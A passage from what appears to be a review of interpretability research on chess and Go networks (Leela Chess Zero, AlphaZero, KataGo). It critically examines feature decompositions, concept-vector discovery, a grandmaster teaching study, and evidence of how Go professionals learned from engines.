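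$$\lVert \mathbf{Z}-\mathbf{\Omega}\mathbf{F}\rVert^2,\qquad \mathbf{\Omega}\ge 0,\quad \mathbf{F}\ge 0$$

Each row of **F** is a factor, a list of 256 numbers, and **Ω** contains the amount of each factor in each square. Suppose each square had three numbers and there were two factors, (2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). A square with activations (4, 2, 6) would then be twice the first factor plus twice the second. Because no entry can be negative, factors cannot cancel each other, which tends to make them easier to read as parts of a whole.

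The researchers used 36 factors for each of the 20 layers and drew them on the board by shading the squares where each was strong. One factor in layer 3 counts the enemy pieces that can move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another appears to mark the player's better moves, including the capture of an undefended queen. A first-layer factor for diagonal moves shows only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. Because the network is convolutional, it needs several layers to compute how far a bishop can go.

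The method produced these findings, including the one about attack counts, without a list of human concepts, but a person still had to recognise the pattern in a drawing. McGrath and colleagues say that such an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues point out that they may have used the wrong number of factors, or that a late layer may no longer keep information about a square at that square. A factor may also be too complex to understand without the earlier ones it builds on. These explanations are more ordinary than calling the factors alien, as Lomasov and colleagues did with the late layers of another chess network.

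They also examined single activations, measuring how each one varied with the pieces on every square across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation responded to opposing pawns in the centre from the first layer to the last. Another responded to an enemy bishop in the centre in the first layer and to a knight on c3 in the last.

Correlations like these can mislead. One first-layer activation appeared to respond to rooks in the corners, even though it receives information only from the squares around e4. The pattern it detects occurs mostly in openings, before the rooks have moved.

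### Longer lists of features

Thirty-six factors may be too few. If a layer represents thousands of patterns, each factor will blend many of them. Sparse decomposition allows many more features but lets only a few be active at once.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied one version of this idea to Leela Chess Zero. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations **h** into features **f**, then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

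$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_e),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=W_d\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total size of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero.

Poupart wanted features that relate to plans, so the autoencoder learned from pairs of positions. One position came from the line of play that Leela's search preferred and the other from a worse line with the same starting point. Poupart divided the features into common ones, **c**, and differentiating ones, **d**, and added a further penalty:

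$$\lVert\mathbf{c}^+-\mathbf{c}^-\rVert_1+\lVert\mathbf{d}^+\odot\mathbf{d}^-\rVert_1$$

The plus sign marks the better line and the minus sign the worse one. The first term is zero when the common features are the same in both positions. The second term multiplies each differentiating feature's values in the two positions, so it is zero when no such feature is active in both.

If the differentiating features captured what makes a plan good, a classifier should be able to use them to tell which kind of line a position came from. A linear probe using them reached an F1 score (a measure of how well a classifier picks out one class) of only 0.566, compared with 0.537 for the common features. Random guessing would score 0.5 if half the positions came from each kind of line. Poupart's text says that the common features did better, which contradicts these figures, but both sets did poorly. Poupart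 also illustrates features that seem to respond to protection of the king and to threats by rooks. Poupart calls these examples "cherry-picked", so they show that some features look familiar but not how many.

### Checking features against written rules

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* goes further in testing what features mean. Lin and colleagues decomposed a Leela network that has 15 layers and represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Each layer has an attention part and a part that processes each square separately. For the second part, they trained a transcoder, which predicts the part's output from its input using 16,384 features, only 30 of which are active on any square. They trained a similar replacement for the attention part, also with 16,384 features. Both were trained on positions from human games on Lichess.

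Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to above 2100, scored features from 1 to 5 for consistency, meaning how much the squares that activate a feature have in common. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73, and the network's individual neurons 2.05. The players found none of the three kinds very complex, with average complexity scores between 1.45 and 2.54.

A consistent feature may not match a concept that players already use. A player might recognise a pattern that nobody had named before. That would make the feature legible in one respect, though a full test of legibility would require the player to apply the pattern. The ratings therefore suggest that people can make sense of many features, but they don't show that the network rediscovered human concepts.

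Chess allows a stricter test, because for many features a researcher can write a rule and check it by computer. Precision is the share of a feature's activations where the rule holds. Recall is the share of cases covered by the rule where the feature is active. Lin and colleagues report both for 21 features, including these:

| What the feature appears to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
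| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A square of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |

Suppose a set of boards contains 1,000 squares where the enemy queen threatens mate. A feature with the figures in the table would be active on about 149 squares, and 100 of those would be real threats. That precision is impressive for such a rare pattern, but the feature misses the other 900 threats, so "mate threat" is too broad a name for it.

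Lin and colleagues attribute low recall partly to feature splitting, in which the network's features are more specific than the human rule. One feature might respond to mates along a diagonal and another to mates beside a castled king. The network would then have the human concept in several pieces, much as Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis predicts. But the pieces might also follow a distinction that players don't make, which a label based on the human rule would hide. The method may lower recall too, because the test ignores activations below 10% of a feature's maximum and the decomposition allows only 30 features per square.

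Low recall also limits what an intervention can show, since ablating this one feature would leave intact whatever covers the other 90% of threats.

### The missed mate

The study's most detailed case is a position where White can checkmate by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture with check. The same network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, so such failures are rare.

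Several features behind the mating move make sense to a chess player. Three attention features carry information from White's bishop on d3 to h7, where the bishop protects the queen. When Lin and colleagues strongly suppressed these features, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7, where a knight blocks the rook, but not on h7 behind the knight. Copying this activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, cut the probability of the mating move to 9.3%.

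It is less obvious why the network did not favour the mating move more strongly. Removing White's pawn on g2, which seems unrelated to the mate, raised the move's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but ablating the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence. In their account, the pawn protects White's queen on h3, and without that protection the network favours moving the queen.

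The pawn feature clearly affects the network's choice of move, but this explanation accounts for little of the effect. Ablating the pawn feature raised the probability of the mating move by 62 percentage points, while suppressing the feature that tracks the queen's protection raised it by only 3.6. The researchers also propose that the network detects a rook threat on g7 once the pawn feature is removed, but simulating that threat lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by only 3.2 points. The diagnosis resembles the preference against risk that Sandmann and colleagues found in another Leela network, though it rests on a single puzzle rather than the thousands they used.

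Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The average overlap, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. A player comparing two moves would usually apply the same ideas, such as king safety, to both. The network's features seem more closely tied to particular moves. Location explains some of this, since the overlap rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

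### How representative are the examples?

The decomposition contains 491,520 features, with two kinds in each of 15 layers. Lin and colleagues checked 21 of them against rules, about one in 23,000, and chose ones they could interpret. These features show that the network represents some familiar patterns, but they can't show what share of the network consists of such patterns.

Researchers could estimate that share from a random sample of the half a million features. If players could explain 60 of 100 randomly chosen features, the true share would probably be between 50% and 70%, however long the full list was. Monroe and colleagues' sample of 40 features from the human-trained Maia-3 network comes closer to this approach. Ideally, players would also write a rule for each sampled feature and test it on new positions.

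Even a random sample would cover only what the decomposition captures. Lin and colleagues report that their features explain more than 60% of the variation in every part of the network, so nearly 40% could be unexplained in the part they fit worst. Features learned from human games may also miss patterns that occur mainly in self-play.

### Finding the vector behind a plan

These methods produce long lists of features, and people have to pick out the interesting ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead search for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack but could learn. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, represent it as a vector in AlphaZero's activations, and look for concepts that give rise to a plan of several moves.

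The researchers begin with positions from AlphaZero's own games and compare two versions of the program that are 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. They keep the positions where the two versions' policy outputs favour different moves, because any difference between the versions is something AlphaZero learned late in training.

In one of their examples, White has a queen and rooks near an exposed black king. The researchers say most players would continue the attack with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

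To find what lies behind such a choice, the researchers take the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and several lines that it rejects. They then look for the vector **v** that solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}}\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z}^+_t\ \ge\ \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z}^-_{t,j}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde T$$

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and **z**ₜ,ⱼ⁻ is the list at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move *j*. *T* is the length of the preferred line, and the last branching point *T̃* comes five moves before its end. The constraints require **v** to score each position in the preferred line at least as high as its rejected counterparts. Of the vectors that do so, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually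 makes most entries zero.

A vector of zeros satisfies every constraint as written, so the inequality needs a margin. In this invented example with three activations and one rejected line, the preferred line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected one.

| Position | Activations | Score with **v** = (2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, move 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Rejected line, move 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8 |
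| Preferred line, move 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Rejected line, move 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6 |

The smallest solution uses only the first activation, which is 0.5 higher in the preferred line both times.

The researchers reverse the inequality when a line is best because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. They ignore pairs of lines with similar search ratings, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

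A solution by itself is weak evidence of a concept. In the layer where the researchers show most of their analysis, **v** has 16,384 entries, while a ten-move line with five branching points gives only about 50 constraints. With so many more entries than constraints, some vector will separate almost any two lines, whether or not a concept explains the choice between them.

Schut and colleagues tested the method on known concepts, using positions known to contain them, and report that it found high-quality vectors from little data. This shows that the optimisation works when labels mark where a concept occurs. It is weaker evidence that comparing lines from a search tree isolates a single concept, which is the difficult part of searching without labels.

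An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), includes an amplification test, a form of steering in which the researchers strengthen a concept's vector. This test is the most relevant check of whether AlphaZero uses a concept, because the vector only helps select positions in the rest of the procedure.

### Can another network learn the concept?

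Many of the vectors will fit only one position, by accident. To filter these out, the researchers collect more positions, which they call prototypes, where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They use some of the prototypes to teach an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, the student.

The student has to know chess but not the concept. For each concept, the researchers take the latest checkpoint whose preferred move matches AlphaZero's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes set aside for testing. They then train it on the other prototypes to reduce

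$$\sum_{x}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\,\pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

where *x* runs over the prototypes and π is a network's move probabilities. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The student never receives the vector itself. Afterwards, the researchers test how often it picks AlphaZero's move in prototypes it has not seen.

This stage discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the concepts the researchers illustrate, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught the student to match AlphaZero's moves about as often as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training did.

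Other students learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games, labelled with AlphaZero's moves. They improved less on the concept's test positions than the students trained on prototypes, as you would expect if the prototypes taught the concept. But they also improved less on random positions, where the concept should have given no particular advantage. The prototypes may therefore be better training material in general. Training some students on prototypes of a different concept would better separate this effect from learning the concept.

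This method cannot measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is alien. The 97.6% of candidates that the filter rejected would include any concept that nobody could learn from examples, but also accidental vectors and concepts that earlier checkpoints already had. People may not understand the concepts that pass the filter either, because the student has the same architecture as its teacher and has already trained on many self-play games.

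### Are the concepts new to people?

The last filter compares each vector with AlphaZero's games and with human games. The researchers run positions from both through AlphaZero's network and find the main directions in which the activations vary. Write **u**ᵢᴴ for the directions from human games and **u**ᵢᴬ for those from AlphaZero's. The novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^H_i\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^A_i\Big\rVert^2$$

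Each term is the error that remains after rebuilding **v** as well as possible from *k* directions. A positive score means the vector can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching filter, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty filter.

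This standard is lenient because a vector would pass even if its error was 0.30 when rebuilt from human games and 0.29 when rebuilt from AlphaZero's, as long as AlphaZero's error stayed lower. The candidate vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from those games. Deriving vectors from human games in the same way and counting how many pass as "novel" would help check this.

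Schut and colleagues also compare the rank of the activations from each set of games, as separate evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, and they treat it as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They use 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size does not limit the rank.

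| Positions from | Network input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions at layer 19, about 5% more, even though their input has slightly lower rank. Schut and colleagues infer that the difference does not come from greater variety in the positions themselves.

However, equal rank at the input doesn't rule this out. Suppose the input has two numbers, one for an exposed king and one for an open file, and the network computes a third that is 1 only when both are present. In one set of games, positions have either an exposed king or an open file but never both, so their rank is 2 both at the input and inside the network. Another set also includes positions with both. Its input rank is still 2, but its rank inside the network is 3. The extra direction comes from an unfamiliar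 combination of two familiar ideas, and the network responds to that combination the same way whoever played the game.

The totals are also weak evidence of how much the two sets of directions overlap. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games must have at least 412 directions that the human games lack, but the human games could also have many directions not found in AlphaZero's.

A bigger problem is that humans may know a concept that doesn't appear in a sample of their games. Grandmasters know plans they seldom get to play, because opponents prevent them or because the plans come up only in analysis. Both measures also depend on AlphaZero's encoding of the human games. Its activations for a position from a grandmaster game reflect what AlphaZero computes about the position, not what the player was thinking, so they would not show an idea that guided the player if AlphaZero did not represent it.

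Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure of novelty because judging it directly is subjective. They acknowledge that a newly discovered concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrifice or long-term weakness, and new only in where and how it applies. Their definition of superhuman knowledge also includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. By that definition they probably did find something new, but this is a weaker claim than saying AlphaZero has ideas people have never had.

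They also used a graph to connect one discovered concept to human ones, based on how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together. The discovered concept was linked to space and to recapturing pieces. They showed a grandmaster two examples of it in a teaching experiment, but concede that it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common. A stricter test of novelty would try to rebuild each discovered vector from the vectors of known concepts and their combinations. If little of the vector remained unexplained, AlphaZero would have found a new use for familiar ideas. A large remainder would be a better candidate for a concept that people lack, provided it still helped a student choose the right moves.

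## Whether people can learn what the networks know

A concept is legible only if a person can recognise and apply it, so showing that another network can learn it is not enough. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach four of the world's best chess players the concepts that passed their filters. Go offers a different kind of evidence, because a whole profession has studied with self-play programs for years.

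### The grandmaster experiment

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world championship title of some kind. Schut and colleagues wanted players this strong because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn something beyond it.

Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, the player chose a move in four positions per concept. In the second, the player studied the same positions with the continuations AlphaZero's search selected. In the third, the player chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. The researchers never labelled or described the concepts, so the players had to work out from the moves alone what the positions had in common. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

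| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

These counts come from the 2025 version of the study, which does not identify which player is which. The 2023 version gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The 2025 version lists only 15 puzzles for that phase but still reports the 6-point gain from the 2023 version.

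### How certain is the improvement?

If each puzzle is an independent trial, the standard error of the pooled change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{52}+\frac{0.47\times 0.53}{51}}\approx 0.092$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 40 percentage points. The players probably did improve, but the true gain could be negligible or very large. Puzzles on the same concept are also not fully independent, because a player who misses the idea once is likely to miss it again, and this could make the interval wider.

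Much of the gain comes from the first grandmaster, whose score started at zero and so could not fall. The other grandmasters together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a rise of 16 percentage points with an interval from −5 to 38.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain highly significant but looks too small. The smallest standard error consistent with eight rises, three ties, two falls and a total of 11 extra correct answers is 0.32. With that figure, the average gain could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, which is close to the pooled estimate. If studying made no difference, and scores were equally likely to rise or fall on the ten concepts where they changed, at least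 eight would rise about 5% of the time.

Schut and colleagues themselves call the human study "preliminary" and present it as a proof of concept.

### The bishop that moves twice

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on one concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White, a natural move that brings out the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5 instead. Black replies 9...h6, attacking the bishop with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

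Both sides have spent one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. This difference matters in AlphaZero's main line, where Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes Black's pawn there.

On move 12, Black's knight jumps to g4 and leaves White's queen under attack from a bishop. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, with no immediate checkmate. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 has weakened the shelter around Black's king, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

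In another puzzle for the concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet 21.Qd2. In one of its lines, this move prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, close to White's own king on b1. A player who values material and king safety would not consider that sacrifice first. The grandmaster who studied this line called 21.Qd2 useful but the pawn advance "not natural". The researchers say both puzzles begin with a quiet move that improves White's pieces and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice, but they warn that this description may oversimplify what the vector represents.

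The queen sacrifice also illustrates the main doubt about the experiment, which is that the grandmasters may have missed moves like 9.Bg5 because of weaker calculation rather than a missing concept. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a review of the study on the chess website Lichess, points out that people often notice a familiar idea in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line. Every grandmaster knows about provoking a pawn weakness, but seeing that this one makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later takes calculation, at which AlphaZero is far better.

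This explains the low scores in the first phase well, but it explains the improvement less completely, because studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world-class player noticeably better at calculation. Unless the improvement was luck, the players must have learned something from the solutions, perhaps the concept or perhaps a more general lesson about where to look.

### A concept that didn't take

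The 2023 version also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. In the first phase, the player found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance to g4. In the third phase, after studying the solutions, the player rejected AlphaZero's 18.a4, another pawn advance. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as one possible reason for disappointing results. A player who has just seen several surprising solutions may distrust a move that looks straightforward.

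If a concept of AlphaZero's were alien to people, you might expect them to fail both before and after the lesson. This player succeeded before it and failed after it. The two positions may have had less in common for a person than for AlphaZero, or the player may have been able to apply the idea in one setting but not the other. With so few puzzles per concept, the first success could also quite possibly have been a good guess. The failure is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero's concept is alien, and a gain on a single concept is likewise weak evidence that people can understand what AlphaZero knows.

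### What else could have raised the scores?

The study's most serious gap is that it had no control group. Nobody studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have primed players to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves in general, but argue that players at this level routinely look for such moves, so priming should affect them less than it would weaker players.

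That reply is reasonable but not conclusive. The puzzles come from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagree, so they are unusual even to a grandmaster. After a dozen of them, a player might learn to distrust the natural move without learning any of the three or four concepts. The student networks had also improved on random positions, which suggests that some of what they learned from the examples was general.

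Because the grandmasters studied different sets of concepts, the final test could have included a simple control. Each player could have solved puzzles on their own concepts and on concepts that only another player had studied. Improvement on both would suggest general learning, whereas improvement only on the studied concepts would suggest that studying those concepts had helped. Researchers could still run this test with other strong players, because Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, though they withheld the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy.

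Another objection is that the players faced different puzzles before and after, and the second set may have been easier. But the researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so the second set could be easier only by chance. The interval from 4 to 40 points allows for this, at least roughly.

A harder objection to answer is that "correct" means only that the player chose AlphaZero's move. A player who finds an equally good alternative gets no credit, and one who has absorbed AlphaZero's style may match its moves more often without playing any better. Schut and colleagues reduce the first problem by ignoring lines with similar search ratings when they derive a concept. They could have measured improvement directly by having an independent engine estimate how much worse each chosen move was than the best one available, before and after the lessons.

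Even if the whole improvement is real, the concepts were a favourable sample, because the filters kept only those that another network could learn from examples. The players still missed more than half of the final puzzles. The experiment makes it plausible that the very best players can understand some of AlphaZero's late knowledge, but it can't show what proportion.

### New ideas, or new uses for old ones?

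The grandmasters described some of the moves as "something new", but the ideas behind them were mostly familiar. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people more in when it applies ideas and how it combines them than in which ideas it has. Human players learn to associate certain kinds of position with certain plans, which saves time but can stop them from considering plans they associate with other kinds of position. AlphaZero formed its own associations. The researchers note that it puts less emphasis on material than human players do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

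People and AlphaZero also have somewhat different aims. AlphaZero trains to find the best move, while a person plays against somebody who gets tired and runs short of time. A plan that is slightly worse in theory may be the better choice if the opponent will find it hard to counter. Some of the difference between human and machine play may therefore come from different aims rather than different concepts.

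If Schut and colleagues are right, probes would tend to miss what is new about AlphaZero. Probes for material, king safety and space could all succeed even if the network weighed these concepts against one another in a way no player would. The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for this, because it predicts that learners will share concepts, not that they will prioritize them the same way in a given position. This makes the hypothesis easier to reconcile with surprising play, but the grandmasters' success then provides less support for it, because they may have learned a new way of choosing among concepts they already shared with AlphaZero.

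### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players have had more time to learn from machines, and thousands of them have tried. The best-known example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person playing it at one in 10,000. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, as saying that players now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Silver adds that professionals study AlphaGo Zero's joseki and use them in top-level competition.

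AlphaGo's surprising move broke a rule taught to beginners, yet people could make sense of it afterwards. This version of AlphaGo had trained on human games before it trained by self-play, so the move is not evidence of what self-play finds unaided.

Larger studies measure the quality of human moves, often by how much each move lowers an engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. A move that takes the estimate from 52% to 49% lowers it by three percentage points. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, summarises several of these studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of decisions in Go was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine based on deep learning appeared. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in under two years at two points above the old level. Younger players improved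 considerably more than older ones.

Better training or stronger competition could have produced the same rise, so Shin and colleagues looked at professionals serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines. Their play did not improve significantly, while their peers' play did. This is good evidence that access to the engines mattered, although the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

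In a separate 2023 study, Shin and colleagues found that novelty also increased after AlphaGo, and that more novel play was associated with better decisions. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, the increase in opening innovation and move quality that Shin's group found occurred in games from 2018 to 2021. The paper's own data for 2016 to 2024 cover 31,559 games by 1,852 human players and exclude all games that involved a superhuman program.

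In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) cite other research that found players converged on fewer patterns. They also cite evidence that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised.

Games can become more novel and less varied at the same time, because novelty compares them with past games and variety compares them with one another. Suppose 100 players are split equally among ten old openings, and then all switch to the same new one. Every game is now novel compared with past games, but the entropy of the players' choices has fallen from 3.3 bits to zero. Professional players who all learned from a single teacher would produce a similar pattern, whether or not they understood what they were taught.

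### Copying and understanding

A player can memorise an engine's moves and reproduce them in positions the engine has analysed without learning the concept behind them. A player who has learned the concept can also respond sensibly when the opponent leaves the prepared line.

Most measures of progress don't distinguish players who understand engine moves from players who copy them. When an engine judges the quality of moves, a copied engine move scores almost perfectly. It may also count as novel, since nobody played it before the engine suggested it. The Korean army comparison shows that access to engines caused the improvement, but access helps players copy at least as much as it helps them understand.

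*PGD (2022)*, an analysis of a large collection of professional games, found that professionals' agreement with an AI's preferred moves rose very sharply after 2016 in the first 50 moves of a game, but much less in later moves. Openings recur often enough to memorise, but by the middle of the game almost every position is new. Much of the change since 2016 therefore looks like imitation. The smaller rise later in the game is harder to explain by memory alone and may reflect some understanding.

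Human play was also becoming more like the machines' long before anyone could copy them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* replayed matches from the last 300 years and found that, over that period, human players increasingly often made the moves that a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would choose. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became public. The paper suggests that people have since been copying the program's solutions and passing them on to one another. Copying cannot explain the earlier rise, so people and a self-play program were independently approaching some of the same answers, as the shared-task explanation would predict.

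### Leaving more of the board unsettled

Cerioli and colleagues measured how far the parts of a Go board depend on one another, which they called strategic tension. This property is difficult to copy move by move. Players can judge each fight by itself when tension is low, but when it is high, a single stone may affect the fate of several groups at once.

To calculate it, they treat groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. The link between points *i* and *j* has the weight

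$$w(i,j)=e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\;\Big|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\Big|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

The first factor reduces the weight as the distance *d* between the two areas grows, with a scale *L*₀ that shrinks as the board fills up. For the second factor, the researchers add a stone at a random empty point and record how much KataGo's prediction of who will own each area changes. They multiply the two changes, Δᵢ and Δⱼ, and average the product over several such stones. The *E* terms adjust for liberties and for the size of a contested area.

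Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these weights, and it grows when many strong links join the same groups. Two groups joined by a link of weight 0.5 have a tension of 0.5. Three separate pairs like this also have a tension of 0.5, because each pair can be settled on its own. Three groups all linked to one another at 0.5 have a tension of 1.

The researchers added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games from each four-year period. The total rose significantly over time (*R*² = 0.643, *p* = 0.002). It was fairly flat until it began to climb in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the climb. Tension in professional games since 2016 is close to Leela Zero's, which is slightly higher around the middle of the game.

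General improvement seems a poor explanation for the professionals' more interconnected style, because among amateurs tension falls with skill. Beginners create a lot of tension by fighting at close quarters and leaving many weak groups, while stronger players settle their groups. Cerioli and colleagues therefore conclude that professionals adopted the style by learning from AI.

The timing supports only part of that conclusion. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo. The researchers connect it to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but top professionals had little reason to imitate programs that were still weaker than they were. Some other change in professional Go may have started the rise, and AlphaGo may then have accelerated it. The trend among amateurs also may not apply to professionals, who gave up beginners' close fighting long ago. Tension could rise as professionals improve,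 even if it falls as beginners improve.

Recent professionals play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with enemy stones, whereas a mixed group of tournament programs plays farther away and makes less contact. So people did not raise the tension by copying where those programs tend to put their stones.

Players' errors are perhaps the most useful evidence of what they understand. In balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the later part of the middlegame as fights accumulate, while those of the tournament programs seem to stay low. Professionals may have learned why it pays to leave fights unresolved but still lack the memory and calculation to manage them. Or they may have copied openings that lead to complicated positions without knowing how to continue once the copied moves ran out. Tension is a measure of the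 position, not of the player's reasons, so it cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. A better test would ask professionals to choose, without an engine, which fights to leave and which to settle in unfamiliar positions. Players from before 2016 who never took up engines could serve as a comparison, if enough of them still compete.

### Extracting shapes for Go players

Go players learned about the machines mostly by studying their moves. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* tries to show them more directly how the network evaluates positions, by finding which combinations of stones influence KataGo's value output.

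The method compares evaluations of the board with different stones removed. Write *v*(*T*) for the network's log-odds that White will win when only the stones in *T* remain out of those under study. The effect of a set of stones *S* acting together is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For two stones, this is *v*(both) − *v*(first) − *v*(second) + *v*(neither). Suppose the log-odds are 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with the first alone, 0.3 with the second alone and 1.1 with both. Together, the two stones raise the log-odds by 0.6 more than the sum of their separate effects, so the network evidently responds to the combination. A similar formula covers cases where any one stone of a set is enough.

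The number of combinations doubles with each added stone, so the researchers studied only ten stones at a time and treated the others as a fixed background. This still produced between 100 and 250 significant combinations for one position, too many for anybody to learn. So they picked out, with professional players' guidance, 50 smaller groups of stones that recur within these combinations, and calculated how much each contributes to White's advantage.

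Some of the results made sense to the professionals. In one game, the network gave a low value to a stone that they also considered a wasted move. They could not explain other results. In the same game, three stones together counted +1.00 in White's favour, but replacing one with a different stone changed the value to −1.15.

These puzzling shapes may be alien concepts or artifacts of the method. Removing stones from a real position produces boards that would hardly ever arise in play, especially when one side has many more stones than the other. The researchers found that the network's evaluations were distorted on such boards and introduced a correction, but some distortion may remain. The professionals were also co-authors, and nobody tested whether a player who studied the shapes could use them in a new position. The method's explanations might be teachable, but there is no evidence yet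 that anyone has learned from them.

### Teaching by conversation

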